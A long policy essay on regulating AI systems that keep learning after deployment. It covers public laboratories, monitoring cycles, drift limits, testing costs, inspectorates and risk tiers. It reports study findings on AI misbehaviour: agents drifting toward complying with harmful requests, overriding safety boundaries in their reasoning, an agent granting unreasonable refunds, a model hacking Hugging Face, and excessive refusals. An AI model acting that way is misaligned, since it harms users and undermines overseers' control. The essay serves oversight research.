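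Large public science projects also tend to be slow. Chatham House notes that CERN's Large Hadron Collider took over 10,000 scientists and engineers a decade to design and build. AI computing centres should be quicker because they can add chips and servers in stages, but delay makes it more expensive to catch up. Abecassis and colleagues use estimates that the cost of the leading training run multiplies by 2.4 each year. At that rate, a competing laboratory that opened two years late would need almost six times its original training budget to match the leaders. If only one laboratory were allowed to run a given class of AI that keeps learning, it would have no leader to match, and slow procurement would mainly postpone its results.

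Public institutions may find it harder to attract good researchers than money. Chatham House warns that a public institution without the most capable systems may seem unattractive to them, and companies can pay more. Abecassis and colleagues are optimistic because 87 of the 100 most cited machine learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the US and China. But that count includes people who grew up in Europe or India and now have good jobs in California, so it is better evidence of where researchers come from than of where they would be willing to work.

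A monopoly would help the laboratory recruit, since anyone who wanted to work on the learning systems reserved for it would have to work there. MAGIC's employment terms might cancel this advantage, because few scientists would welcome monitoring of their private lives and a ban on similar work after they left. The laboratory could apply those terms only to the few people with access to the model weights, and let the others publish.

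Hiring a company to do the work, as the Intelsat plan proposes, would solve part of the staffing problem, but the public body might come to depend on the contractor to explain what the system had learned. Chatham House raises a similar concern about large technology companies gaining control over a public laboratory through their resources and expertise. At a minimum, the staff who test the snapshots should not work for the contractor.

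The last objection is that everything would depend on one institution. This could reduce the risk of theft. If each of five laboratories independently has a 2% chance every year of having its weights stolen, the yearly chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.98⁵, or nearly 10%, compared with 2% for a single, equally secure laboratory. But Forethought expects a single project to attract more serious attacks, and if these raised its risk to 10%, the advantage would disappear. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* cites a RAND Corporation finding that keeping weights from well-resourced attackers, such as states, may be impossible without government help. This supports state protection more than a monopoly, because a government could protect several laboratories.

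A single laboratory is worse at catching scientific errors. If it trusts a test that misses some kind of drift, nobody else has the equipment or the authority to discover the mistake. A second laboratory in another country, with different methods and staff, would be the best remedy. The two should exchange test results and failure reports, but not the learners' updates, which might give both laboratories' learners the same faults.

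### What governments have founded

Governments have paid for public computers and testing institutes, but not for anything like MAGIC. Abecassis and colleagues reported in November 2025 that the EU had commitments of more than €20 billion for AI computing. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer was running with 24,000 AI chips, France expected a large machine, Alice Recoque, in 2026, and five "gigafactories" with over 100,000 chips each were due by 2027. Petropoulos and colleagues describe the existing EU programme, AI Factories, as useful to start-ups and university researchers but too small and scattered to build leading models.

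Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said in 2024 that she would propose a European AI Research Council with an approach similar to CERN's. Britain, the US, Japan and Canada had founded AI safety institutes by then, but the institutes study and test models and do not replace the companies that build them. In January 2023, according to Schneier and Sanders, a task force created by the US Congress recommended $2.6 billion for computing and data. That recommendation, like the later call for a Manhattan Project, left private companies free to develop AI.

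None of these efforts gives public institutions exclusive control over advanced AI. Governments may have founded other public laboratories during 2026, but a monopoly would have required companies to stop developing it, and OpenAI was training its most capable models again in October.

A government that wanted to reserve only a few dangerous AI systems that keep learning could spend less than €30 billion. It could designate a national laboratory or university that already had secure computers and forbid anyone else in the country to run such systems. The antibiotic project might fit in one building. Inspectors who understood what the system had learned would be harder to find, and there is a case for training them before the laboratory opens.

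## Central monitoring of systems that change

Central monitoring would be useful under any of the three options, because companies' products and public laboratories' systems can both drift. A few researchers have written about how to monitor AI that learns after release. Most plans for inspectorates and outside auditors concern advanced AI in general, so applying them to learning systems is an inference.

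### The monitoring cycle

The proposals fit together as a cycle of five steps, which CodeBot, the imaginary coding assistant, can illustrate.

CodeBot's developer first registers it with the central body, stating what CodeBot learns from, which parts can change and whether copies share their updates. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that the AI Act's rule on human oversight already requires some of this from providers of high-risk systems. They have to document whether a system is designed to keep learning and how its overseers' actions affect that learning. If a supervisor overrules CodeBot, for example, it may learn from the correction.

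A system should be registered before its developer uses it internally. The safety evaluator Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

The developer then logs each update. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) treats an agent as a set of parts, such as weights and memory, that an update can alter. It recommends checking safety when the agent adopts a change and again when it uses what it has learned. Each log entry would record the change and the reasons for keeping it. A long series of entries can show drift caused by small changes that may look harmless individually.

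Testers periodically test a snapshot of CodeBot with its memory loaded and its learning switched off. They compare the results with those of the approved version, as the FDA asks makers of medical devices to do. The central body then lets CodeBot continue, pauses its learning, returns it to an earlier version or approves the new one. The body should also keep comparing CodeBot with the first approved version, so that it can't drift far through a series of approved changes.

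| Step | What the central body must see | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Register | The learning method, the sources of experience and the number of copies | The developer; cloud companies could confirm large systems |
| Log updates | What changed, when, from which data and why the system kept it | The developer's training software |
| Test snapshots | Weights and memory, with learning off | The developer gives access; the body or outside testers run the tests |
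| Compare | The approved version and its test results | The body's own records |
| Decide | Results, incident reports and a working earlier version | Testers, users and the developer |

### Testing where a system is heading

A snapshot shows how CodeBot behaves today. Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to study its trajectory too, meaning how its behaviour changes as it learns. They consider it infeasible to test a general-purpose system after every update if it changes often and differently for each user.

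One proposal is for evaluators to put many copies of a system through long periods of simulated use before release. The evaluators can write the tasks, including attacks, or let simulated users react to what each copy does. They can also let a copy choose its next task if the released system could do so. At regular intervals, they pause learning, test the copy's abilities and tendencies, and then let learning resume. For one copy of CodeBot, the share of harmful requests it accepts might be 1%, 1%, 2% and 5% over four tests.

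Evaluators can use these histories to train a predictive monitor, a separate program that forecasts later behaviour. Each training example combines the system's state, the interactions that followed and the test result at the end. After release, the monitor might estimate the chance that a customer's CodeBot will accept more than 5% of harmful requests within a month. The estimates must be calibrated, so that about one in ten of the copies given a 10% chance exceeds the 5% threshold in that time. The monitor should also warn when a copy is becoming hard to predict, or when its recent history looks like an attack.

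Researchers have tried parts of this monitoring. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) followed agents for up to 800 learning steps and found that they became less safe even when their experience was benign. Giving them experience of refusing requests helped but also made them refuse too much. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) describes a framework that tests agents over simulated lifetimes spanning months, and adds that tests of a learning robot should include changes to its body.

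On forecasting, Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a statistical model that predicted how a language model's behaviour would shift within one session. That is much easier than forecasting lasting changes over months.

An agent's written reasoning may give a monitor early signs of trouble. *SEABench* (2026) compared agents that had changed themselves with unchanged counterparts. In tests with the model Kimi K2.5, the share of reasoning records in which the agent overrode a safety boundary rose from 20.8% to 39.2%, and the share in which it held on to unsupported claims rose from 43.3% to 69.6%. But the reasoning can look fairly harmless when the agent is using a faulty tool that it built earlier.

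### Two obstacles to forecasting

Small differences may grow until prediction fails, as in weather forecasting. Suppose two identical copies of CodeBot serve similar programmers, but one programmer complains about a refusal on the first morning. That copy becomes slightly more willing to comply, so its user starts asking for slightly different things, and after some months the two copies have little in common.

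If a gap between two copies doubles every week, a gap of size d grows after w weeks to

d × 2ʷ.

A forecast is useful until the error in the first measurement has grown large enough to matter. If the error starts at a thousandth of that size and doubles every week, a rate invented for this example, the forecast lasts about ten weeks. Measuring ten times more precisely adds only another 3.3 weeks. Nobody knows whether real learning systems behave this way.

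A system may also have several stable end states, which mathematicians call attractors. A ball released on hilly ground could roll into any of several valleys, but a hundred releases on the same slope may all end in the same one. The customer-service agent that learned to grant unreasonable refunds was somewhat similar. It acted safely in most of its first 60 conversations, so a test that stopped after 50 could easily have missed the later behaviour.

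Good test results can't rule out a bad end state. Even if 300 simulated histories all end well, as many as 1% of such histories could still end badly, since at that rate there would be about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of seeing no bad endings in 300 runs. This limit applies only to customers who resemble the simulated ones, and an attacker would try to behave differently. Sensitivity is also harder to rule out than to demonstrate, because one pair of diverging copies is enough to demonstrate it, while ruling it out requires showing that it is absent in every state the system could reach.

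Pacchiardi and colleagues think developers may be able to design systems that avoid both problems. One option is a contractive update rule, which shrinks the gap between two copies that receive the same experience. If each update reduces the gap by 10%, 20 updates reduce it to 12% of its original size. This makes the copies easier to predict, but they also lose old lessons unless new experience repeats them. Another option is a circuit-breaker that pauses or reverses learning when the monitor can no longer forecast reliably. Developers could choose whether to adopt these designs unless a regulator required them.

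### Drift limits, logs, separation and certification

Fazl Barez, a co-author of the paper, suggested four rules in his January 2026 essay on CodeBot for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. He wrote that none of them was fully developed.

The best-known proposal is a limit on drift, which would require a deployed system to stay within a measurable distance of the version that passed its evaluation. Exceeding that distance would automatically trigger a new evaluation. *Recursive Governance* (2026) tested such limits in a simulation of 17 agents. It divided each agent's drift by the permitted amount, so a score above 1 exceeded the limit. The ten normal agents scored between about 0.6 and 0.9, while the seven that the researchers had deliberately altered scored between 3.3 and 8.3.

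The result is clear, but the alteration was large. With the threshold set another way, three of the normal agents scored above 1.2 and would have raised false alarms. The simulation therefore provides little evidence on whether a limit would catch slow drift in a real system.

Choosing the distance is also difficult. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares how often two versions give each kind of answer. If the current version gives answer i with probability pᵢ and the approved version gives it with probability qᵢ, the distance is

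D = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ).

Suppose CodeBot goes from accepting 1% of harmful requests to accepting 2%, and from formatting half its ordinary answers as lists to formatting 80% that way. D is about 0.004 for the harmful requests and about 0.19, nearly 50 times larger, for the ordinary answers. A regulator using a single limit on D would catch the formatting change and miss the doubling in harmful answers, so it would have to set separate limits for the behaviours it cares about.

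Barez's second proposal is a detailed log of what the model learned in use, so that investigators can work out afterwards how its behaviour changed. The AI Act's article on record-keeping, which *AI Agents Under EU Law* cites, will require a weaker form of logging. Logs are most informative when a system stores what it learns as text. A log of weight changes can show which conversations CodeBot trained on, but someone still has to test CodeBot to find out what it learned from them.

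Barez would also require developers to separate the stable components that carry safety behaviour from the ones that learn. Google's Titans has a similar structure, with a small learning memory attached to a frozen model, though not for this purpose. Separation does not guarantee that safety behaviour will persist. The agent that took notes on software repair became much less likely to refuse harmful requests afterwards, even though its weights were frozen throughout.

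Continuous certification would let regulators see a model's behaviour in real time instead of approving it once. No regulator described here has tried this with a general-purpose learner. Barez also wants test reports to state how long their results should remain valid. For CodeBot, a report might expire after a month or a certain number of updates.

All four rules would be easier to apply if inspectors could look inside the model. Researchers might identify, say, 50 internal features that produce refusals and check that those features still work after every update. This could reveal damage before it affects behaviour and would take far fewer tests than trying every possible prompt. But Barez concedes that the tools don't exist yet, because current methods for studying a model's internals assume that the model doesn't change.

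### What the testing costs

The cost of central monitoring depends heavily on whether customers share one model. Suppose the approved CodeBot accepts 1% of harmful requests and inspectors want to notice if this rises to 2%. They accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting the rise. The number of test prompts they need is

n = [(1.645 × √(0.01 × 0.99) + 0.84 × √(0.02 × 0.98)) / 0.01]²,

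or about 800. The factors 1.645 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The formula assumes that inspectors know the 1% rate precisely from earlier tests.

Each check therefore takes 800 prompts for one shared model and 800 million for a million personal versions. If running and grading each prompt costs one cent, a check costs $8 for the shared model and $8 million for the personal versions. Checking every personal version would also produce about 50,000 false alarms even if none had changed.

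Inspectors can save most of this money by testing a sample. To find out whether the average version has become less safe, they could give one prompt to each of 800 randomly chosen versions, for the same $8. But the average barely changes when only a few versions become unsafe. If 100 of the million versions now accept half of all harmful requests, the average rises only from 1% to 1.005%.

Finding even one of those 100 is much harder. Inspectors would have to sample about 30,000 versions for a 95% chance of including at least one. Giving each version the full 800 prompts would take 24 million prompts, and the sample would include only about three of the 100 on average.

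Giving every version a short test would take less testing. If inspectors gave each version ten prompts and followed up on those that complied at least three times, they would catch about 95% of the badly damaged versions, with roughly 110 false alarms. This would take 10 million prompts, plus the follow-up tests. But it would miss almost every version whose compliance rate had risen only from 1% to 2%, so inspectors would also need the random sample. They could also run more thorough tests on versions that do dangerous work or whose logs show unusually large changes.

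These figures cover only one kind of harm. Tests for bias or deception would need their own prompts, and tests of agents on long tasks would cost far more than a cent each. A regulator could reasonably charge developers for the testing, which would give them a reason to limit how far individual copies can diverge.

### Assessors inside the companies

In late 2026, AI companies began giving outsiders some of the access that central monitoring requires. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, organisations that test or study AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the assessment, they may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that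 six Apollo staff will spend four months examining models during training, testing and internal use, looking for attempts by the models to subvert controls on themselves or their successors.

These arrangements follow a model over time, as monitoring a system that keeps learning would require, but they give assessors incomplete access. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports criticism that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo's staff also have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial with employees it hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Anthropic promises more access in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which says METR has begun to receive access like an employee's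 and will publish its risk assessments.

In both cases the company chooses its assessors, and nothing in these announcements gives them the power to order a pause. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such work may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. A public body with legal powers could overcome some of these limits.

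### A national regulator or an international inspectorate

A national regulator can demand records and fine a company that refuses. *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O’Brien and Ee, 2024) proposes a more modest office for the US. Company staff, government testers and independent researchers would report dangerous new abilities to it, and it would pass the reports to agencies and companies that could prepare defences. The proposal recognises that such abilities can appear after deployment, though it does not discuss continual learning.

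The office would have 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. At a cent per prompt, the same sum would pay to check a million personal CodeBots once. The budget is plausible for sorting reports, but a body that tested learning systems itself would need much more.

A national regulator has little power over a system running abroad. Many people therefore look to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model. Its inspectors check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) explains that the inspectors receive accounts of the material, review each facility's design and visit sites to verify what governments have declared. An inspectorate for learning AI could similarly collect update logs, review how each system learns and test snapshots of it on site. It could also share its testers with smaller countries that can't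 afford their own.

When Iran withheld access to key nuclear facilities, the UN nuclear watchdog could not conclude that the country had kept its declared nuclear material in peaceful use. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that inspectors had not entered those facilities since Israel and the US attacked Iran in June 2025, although they did visit the Bushehr power plant. Libnanews stresses that the lack of verification is not evidence that Iran diverted any material.

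Losing access to a learning system would be worse in one respect than losing access to nuclear material, because the system can keep changing on its own. The International Atomic Energy Agency's last estimate of Iran's most highly enriched uranium, 440.9 kg in June 2025, is old, but uranium does not become more enriched unless someone processes it. A year-old test of a learning system would be a poor guide to its present abilities.

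National regulators and an international body can divide the work. National regulators are better placed to run the monitoring cycle and order companies to stop. An international body could set common tests, compare results across countries and check that governments aren't exempting their own laboratories. It would still depend on governments to enforce its findings. Similarly, in September 2026, the IAEA's board could only refer Iran to the UN Security Council.

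### The dispute over a laboratory or an inspectorate

Some advocates of a treaty on AI argued in 2026 that an inspectorate matters more than a joint laboratory, or "CERN for AI". In their view, the main obstacles to safe AI are weak enforcement and a lack of political will, and more research would do little about either. A laboratory that merged the leading companies and paused their race might help, but governments are unlikely to create one. Any laboratory they did create would more likely be a new public one that trailed the companies by two or three generations of models and left their incentives unchanged.

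These advocates would start with a treaty that sets red lines no AI developer may cross, and then create a body to verify compliance. They point out that governments often agree on a goal before settling the technical details, as they did to protect the ozone layer. The proposal has some diplomatic support. The AI safety campaigner Charbel-Raphaël reports that France asked the UN Security Council to have advanced AI governed as nuclear technology was after 1945, with independent evaluation of models.

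Supporters of a laboratory reply that inspectors need reliable systems to inspect. Juijn and colleagues want a European research centre mainly because they consider trustworthy AI an unsolved challenge. The argument is particularly strong for systems that keep learning, because nobody has shown how to predict what such a system will do in six months.

In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, Brundage describes an inspectorate that would track the supply of computing hardware and inspect the largest data centres. He argues from Iran's case that it would not be enough to prevent international crises over AI. Inspectors can report that a government has shut them out, but other governments then have to decide how to respond.

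The case against a publicly funded laboratory that competes directly with the leading AI companies is convincing. One former supporter, a co-author of a CERN for AI plan, wrote in a comment on the blog Silicon Continent that he had moved away from the idea. But the argument doesn't apply to a small laboratory that develops tests for learning systems, because it wouldn't need to keep up with OpenAI. Simulated histories of today's simpler learners would be enough to begin with. An inspectorate for systems that keep learning should come first, because companies already run them, but it will need the laboratory's help to become good at its job.

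### Privacy, competence and secrecy

Monitoring a system that learns from people also means monitoring those people. CodeBot's update log would contain customers' unpublished code, and a personal assistant's log might include its owner's illnesses and debts. A central body that collected these logs would hold detailed records of millions of people's lives, which a government could misuse.

The body doesn't need to hold the raw data. A developer could keep each batch and send only a digital fingerprint, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the batch. Inspectors could ask to see the batch if an incident made it relevant. Tests of personal versions could run automatically where those versions are stored and report only scores. Some conflicts would remain. For example, if a customer has conversations deleted, investigators lose part of the log, but the weights may retain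 what the system learned from them.

A regulator may also struggle to understand what it receives. Three outside researchers spent six days on site when they investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. The researchers said these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Daily update logs from many developers would contain far more material, so the regulator would probably have to use AI to read them. It should use a frozen model so that its own tools don't drift.

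Hiring enough experts will be expensive. Kraprayoon and colleagues budget $400,000 a year for each staff member. A regulator could share specialists with the safety evaluators, but only if they had no financial ties to the companies they inspected.

Companies will resist disclosure for commercial reasons. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, describes negotiations in which Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic says this doesn't accurately describe all its discussions and that evaluators it has previously worked with decide what to publish. OpenAI says it redacts confidential information but doesn't seek to approve whole reports.

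One measure under discussion would stop evaluators from working inside two companies at once. This would protect trade secrets, but a central monitor has to compare companies to recognise a kind of drift that several of them share. The law could instead require public inspectors to keep what they learn confidential and penalise leaks.

Some secrecy is justified even without a commercial motive. Anthropic notes that some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors. Snapshots of every company's learning system would be especially attractive to thieves, so the body should test them on the developers' premises and keep only the snapshots' fingerprints and the test results. It could still publish which version it tested, when, and whether the developer withheld anything. Apollo Research obtained a similar right from OpenAI to publicly explain the limits of its work.

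### Learners on private hardware

None of this covers a person who downloads an open model and lets it learn at home on a few chips. Inspectors would struggle to find so few chips. Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy told Lenta.ru in October 2026 that an AI counterpart to the IAEA was unlikely because the spread of AI is so hard to control.

A central body could monitor the companies that host modified models for others, rather than search people's computers. It could also test popular open models to see how they change when they learn from ordinary use, and warn users about the ones that lose their safeguards quickly.

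For the rest, it would have to look for signs of harm. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest borrowing from drug safety, where doctors and patients report side effects after a medicine goes on sale. Mathias Cormann, the head of the OECD, has called coordinated transparency and incident reporting the most critical safety infrastructure to develop now for advanced AI, according to Digital Watch Observatory's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*. If several hospitals reported similar break-ins, investigators might trace them to one modified model and warn others, though they might never find out who was running it.

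## Deciding which systems qualify

No central body could monitor every system that learns, and most systems don't need monitoring. Somebody has to decide which systems companies may sell freely, which need monitoring, and which are too dangerous to sell. The decision could depend on how much computing power went into training, what the system can do in tests, how independently and widely it works, how it updates, how many people it can affect, or whether anyone can undo its mistakes. Most existing schemes rely on computing power or test results. They concern advanced AI in general, so applying them to systems that keep learning is mostly an inference.

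### Training compute and the one-third rule

Training compute, measured in FLOP, is the easiest test to apply because a company can work it out from figures it already has. For a typical language model with P parameters that trains on D tokens, the total is about

C ≈ 6 × P × D.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, though the provider can show otherwise. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also cover "downstream modifiers", companies that train somebody else's model further. A modifier takes on a provider's duties if its own training uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If it doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP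 for any other general-purpose model. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

Suppose a firm takes a model with 100 billion parameters, whose developer used 10²⁵ FLOP, and lets it learn from 10 billion tokens of customers' work a day. The learning uses

6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10⁹) = 6 × 10²¹ FLOP a day.

A third of 10²⁵ is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, so the firm reaches the threshold after about 556 days. The Commission accepts estimates up to 30% out, so the firm could reach it after between 390 and 720 days. The calculation assumes that all the daily updates count as one modification, but the guidelines leave unclear whether they do.

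The size of the model makes no difference here, because P appears in both the original total and the addition. A third of the compute means a third as many tokens as the original developer used, or about 5.6 trillion in this case. The amount of text is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour will change. Betley and colleagues made models broadly misaligned with 6,000 examples of insecure code. If each example had 500 tokens, the firm's model would take in that much text in 26 seconds, using less than a millionth of the threshold. Customers' work would rarely contain such concentrated bad material, so a dangerous change would probably take longer than that, but it could clearly come long before day 556.

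The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes one third as a high threshold that most fine-tuning will not reach. A high threshold is sensible if the aim is to spare small companies paperwork, but it is not a measure of safety.

The rule also depends on who does the training. If the original developer continues the training, the one-third test never applies, because the European Commission treats all later training by the same provider as part of one model's life. The developer of a model with systemic risk must instead assess and reduce the risks continuously, which suits a learning system better than a threshold does. The developer of a smaller model must track its total training compute. At 6 × 10²¹ FLOP a day, a model that started at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP would pass 10²⁵ after 167 days. However, training after deployment may not count toward the total, because a recital in the Act describes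 it as compute used before deployment.

When customers' work trains a model on the developer's servers, it may be unclear who is modifying the model. The Commission would decide case by case and suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor. If so, the developer would usually remain responsible.

A test based on training compute misses learning that a system keeps in storage rather than in its weights. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes an agent with frozen weights that improved through feedback on its work, such as a verdict on the outcome or a later correction. Only its memory carried over from one trial to the next, so its learning added nothing to its training compute. The memory remained useful when a different model read it.

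Thresholds also go out of date. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would soon pass the EU's compute threshold, which dates from 2023, and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local firms. Raising it would reduce that burden, but better training methods also let smaller models become dangerous. Compute is useful mainly for deciding which systems a regulator should look at first.

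### Measured capability

Testing what a system can do comes closer to measuring its danger. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares 12 AI companies' policies, some of which have since changed. Nine of the 12 set thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons or automating AI research. The EU's code of practice requires signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one the model has not yet reached. As a system keeps learning, testers can check whether it has reached that tier.

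Capability is harder to measure than compute because a poorly designed test can miss an ability. Only seven of the 12 policies include plans to draw out a model's full abilities. Learning adds a problem with scoring. Suppose an agent tries to break into a test network four times. It fails once, learns from the failure, and succeeds three times. One common score, pass^k, is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the four all succeeded:

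pass^k = C(3, k) / C(4, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The agent scores 0.75 for k = 1, 0.5 for k = 2, 0.25 for k = 3 and 0 for k = 4. As *Learning on the Job* points out about ordinary tasks, at k = 4 this agent looks the same as one that never succeeded. A regulator that relied on that score would record no ability in an agent that had just learned to break in. Testers should keep the results in order and give most weight to the latest.

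They should also retest old behaviour. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other machines, reports that fine-tuning a system on one task after another can teach it new tasks better than specialised continual-learning methods do, though the system retains old tasks less well. A test of new skills alone would favour such a system and might miss that it no longer refuses requests it used to refuse. *Thomson* (2026), which describes further training an existing model for professional work, similarly argues for measuring how the model changed from its starting version as well as its final ability.

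### Aguirre's tiers

The physicist Anthony Aguirre argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) for preventing AGI and superintelligence while allowing more controllable kinds of AI. He thinks the most acute risks arise when a system combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He also regards compute as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for risk.

Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* define the three properties. A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out long tasks or complex real-world actions without much human supervision, or if someone could easily make it do so. Strong generality means a wide range of uses, including tasks it was not specifically trained for, and a significant ability to learn new ones. Strong intelligence means matching human experts at the tasks it does best, and a general system must do so across a broad range. The number of strong properties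 determines the tier. (A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use.)

| Tier | Which systems | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three | No requirement | No requirement |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | No requirement | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on risk and use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
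| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees limited risk, plus features such as a permanent kill switch |
| RT-4 | Over 10²⁷ FLOP in training, or 10²⁰ FLOP a second in use | Prohibited until an international agreement raises the cap | Prohibited on the same terms |

An earlier version, the Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025), places AlphaFold in RT-1 because it beats any human at its one task but is neither general nor autonomous. It places OpenAI's o3 in RT-2 because o3 is both general and intelligent.

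The tiers are more useful than compute for classifying a system that learns, because they depend on what the system can do now. An office chatbot in RT-2 would move to RT-3 once it had learned to finish long jobs unsupervised. The phrase about making a system autonomous "easily" also helps, although it is as vague as the similar wording in the Sanders-Casar bill. The compute cap would make little difference, because even if fine-tuning compute were added to the original total, as Aguirre proposes, the firm in the earlier example would need about 450 years to get from 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

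The earlier version was stricter about RT-3, requiring mathematical proof that people could control the system. Aguirre's essay, published a month later, requires a safety case instead. A proof for a learning system would have to cover every state it could reach through learning. Until someone can produce such a proof, the earlier requirement would amount to a ban.

The tiers don't account for how a system updates or how many people it affects, and they put a system with narrow expertise in virology no higher than RT-1. Aguirre recognises the virology problem in a note in *How to not build AGI* and suggests a higher tier for especially risky uses.

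### Updates, exposure and reversibility

It matters whether a system's updates are bounded, legible and shared, mainly because this determines how reliable other tests remain as the system learns. A capability test, for example, stays informative for longer if the system's learning is bounded. But the kind of update is a poor test by itself, since a system that can only recommend films does not need to be confined to a laboratory, even if its learning is unbounded.

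Registered users are easy to count, but the number of people exposed must also include others whom the system can harm. A recruitment tool may have one user and 10,000 applicants, and the OpenAI model that hacked Hugging Face had no customers. The risk also depends on whether people share a model. Suppose a million people use an assistant, and each model that learns has a 0.1% chance of picking up a harmful habit within a year. If a million copies learn separately, about 1,000 people will get a harmful one. If everyone shares one model, there is a 0.1% chance that all million will. The average number of people affected is the same, but regulators should be stricter with shared models that keep learning, because a hospital system or a power grid can recover from a small, steady number of faults much more easily than from a failure everywhere at once.

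Reversibility means both restoring the system and repairing the harm. *Physical AI* suggests removing records or restoring earlier weights to find out where a learned improvement is stored, and the same method could locate a fault. *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026) tests individual memories this way. In one trial, an agent worked through a series of tasks on a database whose structure changed after task 20. The researchers froze the agent's memory after task 30, then ran tasks 31 to 40 with the complete memory and with a copy missing one entry, repeating each comparison five times. If the agent does better without an entry, the owner can delete that entry. Weights are harder to correct because, as *Physical AI* notes, lessons stored in the same parameters can interfere with one another. The owner may have to restore a whole snapshot and lose good lessons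 along with the bad one.

Restoring a system to an earlier state doesn't make a leaked file private again or revive a patient who has died, so a system whose mistakes are permanent needs a stricter rule than an equally capable one whose mistakes can be undone.

A regulator could start with the cheapest tests, using compute, the number of people exposed and the developer's own description to decide which systems must register. It could then use tests of capability and autonomy, which cost more, to choose an initial rule, and make that rule stricter if updates were shared or unbounded, or if mistakes were hard to undo.

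### Four options and an uncertain risk

Even good tests leave the chance of serious harm uncertain. Suppose selling a learning system freely would bring a benefit of 10 but might cause harm of 1,000, and let p be the chance of that harm. The expected results of four rules, all with invented numbers, are

- market release: 10 − 1,000p
- monitored release: 8 − 200p
- a reserved laboratory: 2 − 20p
- a perfectly enforced ban: 0.

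Market release gives the full benefit and the full risk. Under monitored release, testing and delay lower the net benefit by 2, and monitors prevent 80% of the expected harm by catching faults or limiting the damage. The laboratory prevents 98% of the expected harm but keeps only a fifth of the benefit, because the public gets its findings but not the system. The ban prevents all the harm but gives up all the benefit of learning after release, though everyone can still use frozen models. All four lines depend on the assumptions that benefit and harm can share one scale and that society should care only about the average result. People who want extra protection against a disaster would switch to a stricter rule sooner.

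Market release is best when p is below 0.25%, the point at which its value (10 − 1,000p) equals that of monitored release (8 − 200p). Monitored release is best from 0.25% to 3.3%, the laboratory from 3.3% to 10%, and the ban above 10%. At p = 1%, for example, market release gives 0, monitored release 6, the laboratory 1.8 and the ban 0.

These boundaries depend heavily on how well each rule works. Nobody has shown that monitors can forecast how a general-purpose learner will change, so the 80% figure may be optimistic. If people run illegal systems and 5% of the harm under market release still happens, the ban's result falls from 0 to −50p. Reserving development also requires a ban on everyone else, so its result should usually fall by the same amount, to 2 − 70p. The value of p at which the laboratory and the ban are equally good then stays the same. The laboratory gains an advantage only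 if it reduces evasion, perhaps by giving researchers a legal place to work.

The laboratory could also help a government or a small group abuse its power. If there is a 0.2% chance of an abuse that does 1,000 units of harm, the laboratory's expected result falls by 2, to −20p, and the laboratory is never the best choice.

| Assumption | Market release best | Monitored release best | Laboratory best | Ban best |
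|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | Below 0.25% | 0.25–3.3% | 3.3–10% | Above 10% |
| Monitoring prevents only 50% of harm | Below 0.4% | 0.4–1.25% | 1.25–10% | Above 10% |
| 5% of harm evades both the ban and the reservation | Below 0.25% | 0.25–4.6% | 4.6–10% | Above 10% |
| 5% of harm evades the ban only | Below 0.25% | 0.25–3.3% | Above 3.3% | Never |
| Abuse of the laboratory costs 2 | Below 0.25% | 0.25–4% | Never | Above 4% |
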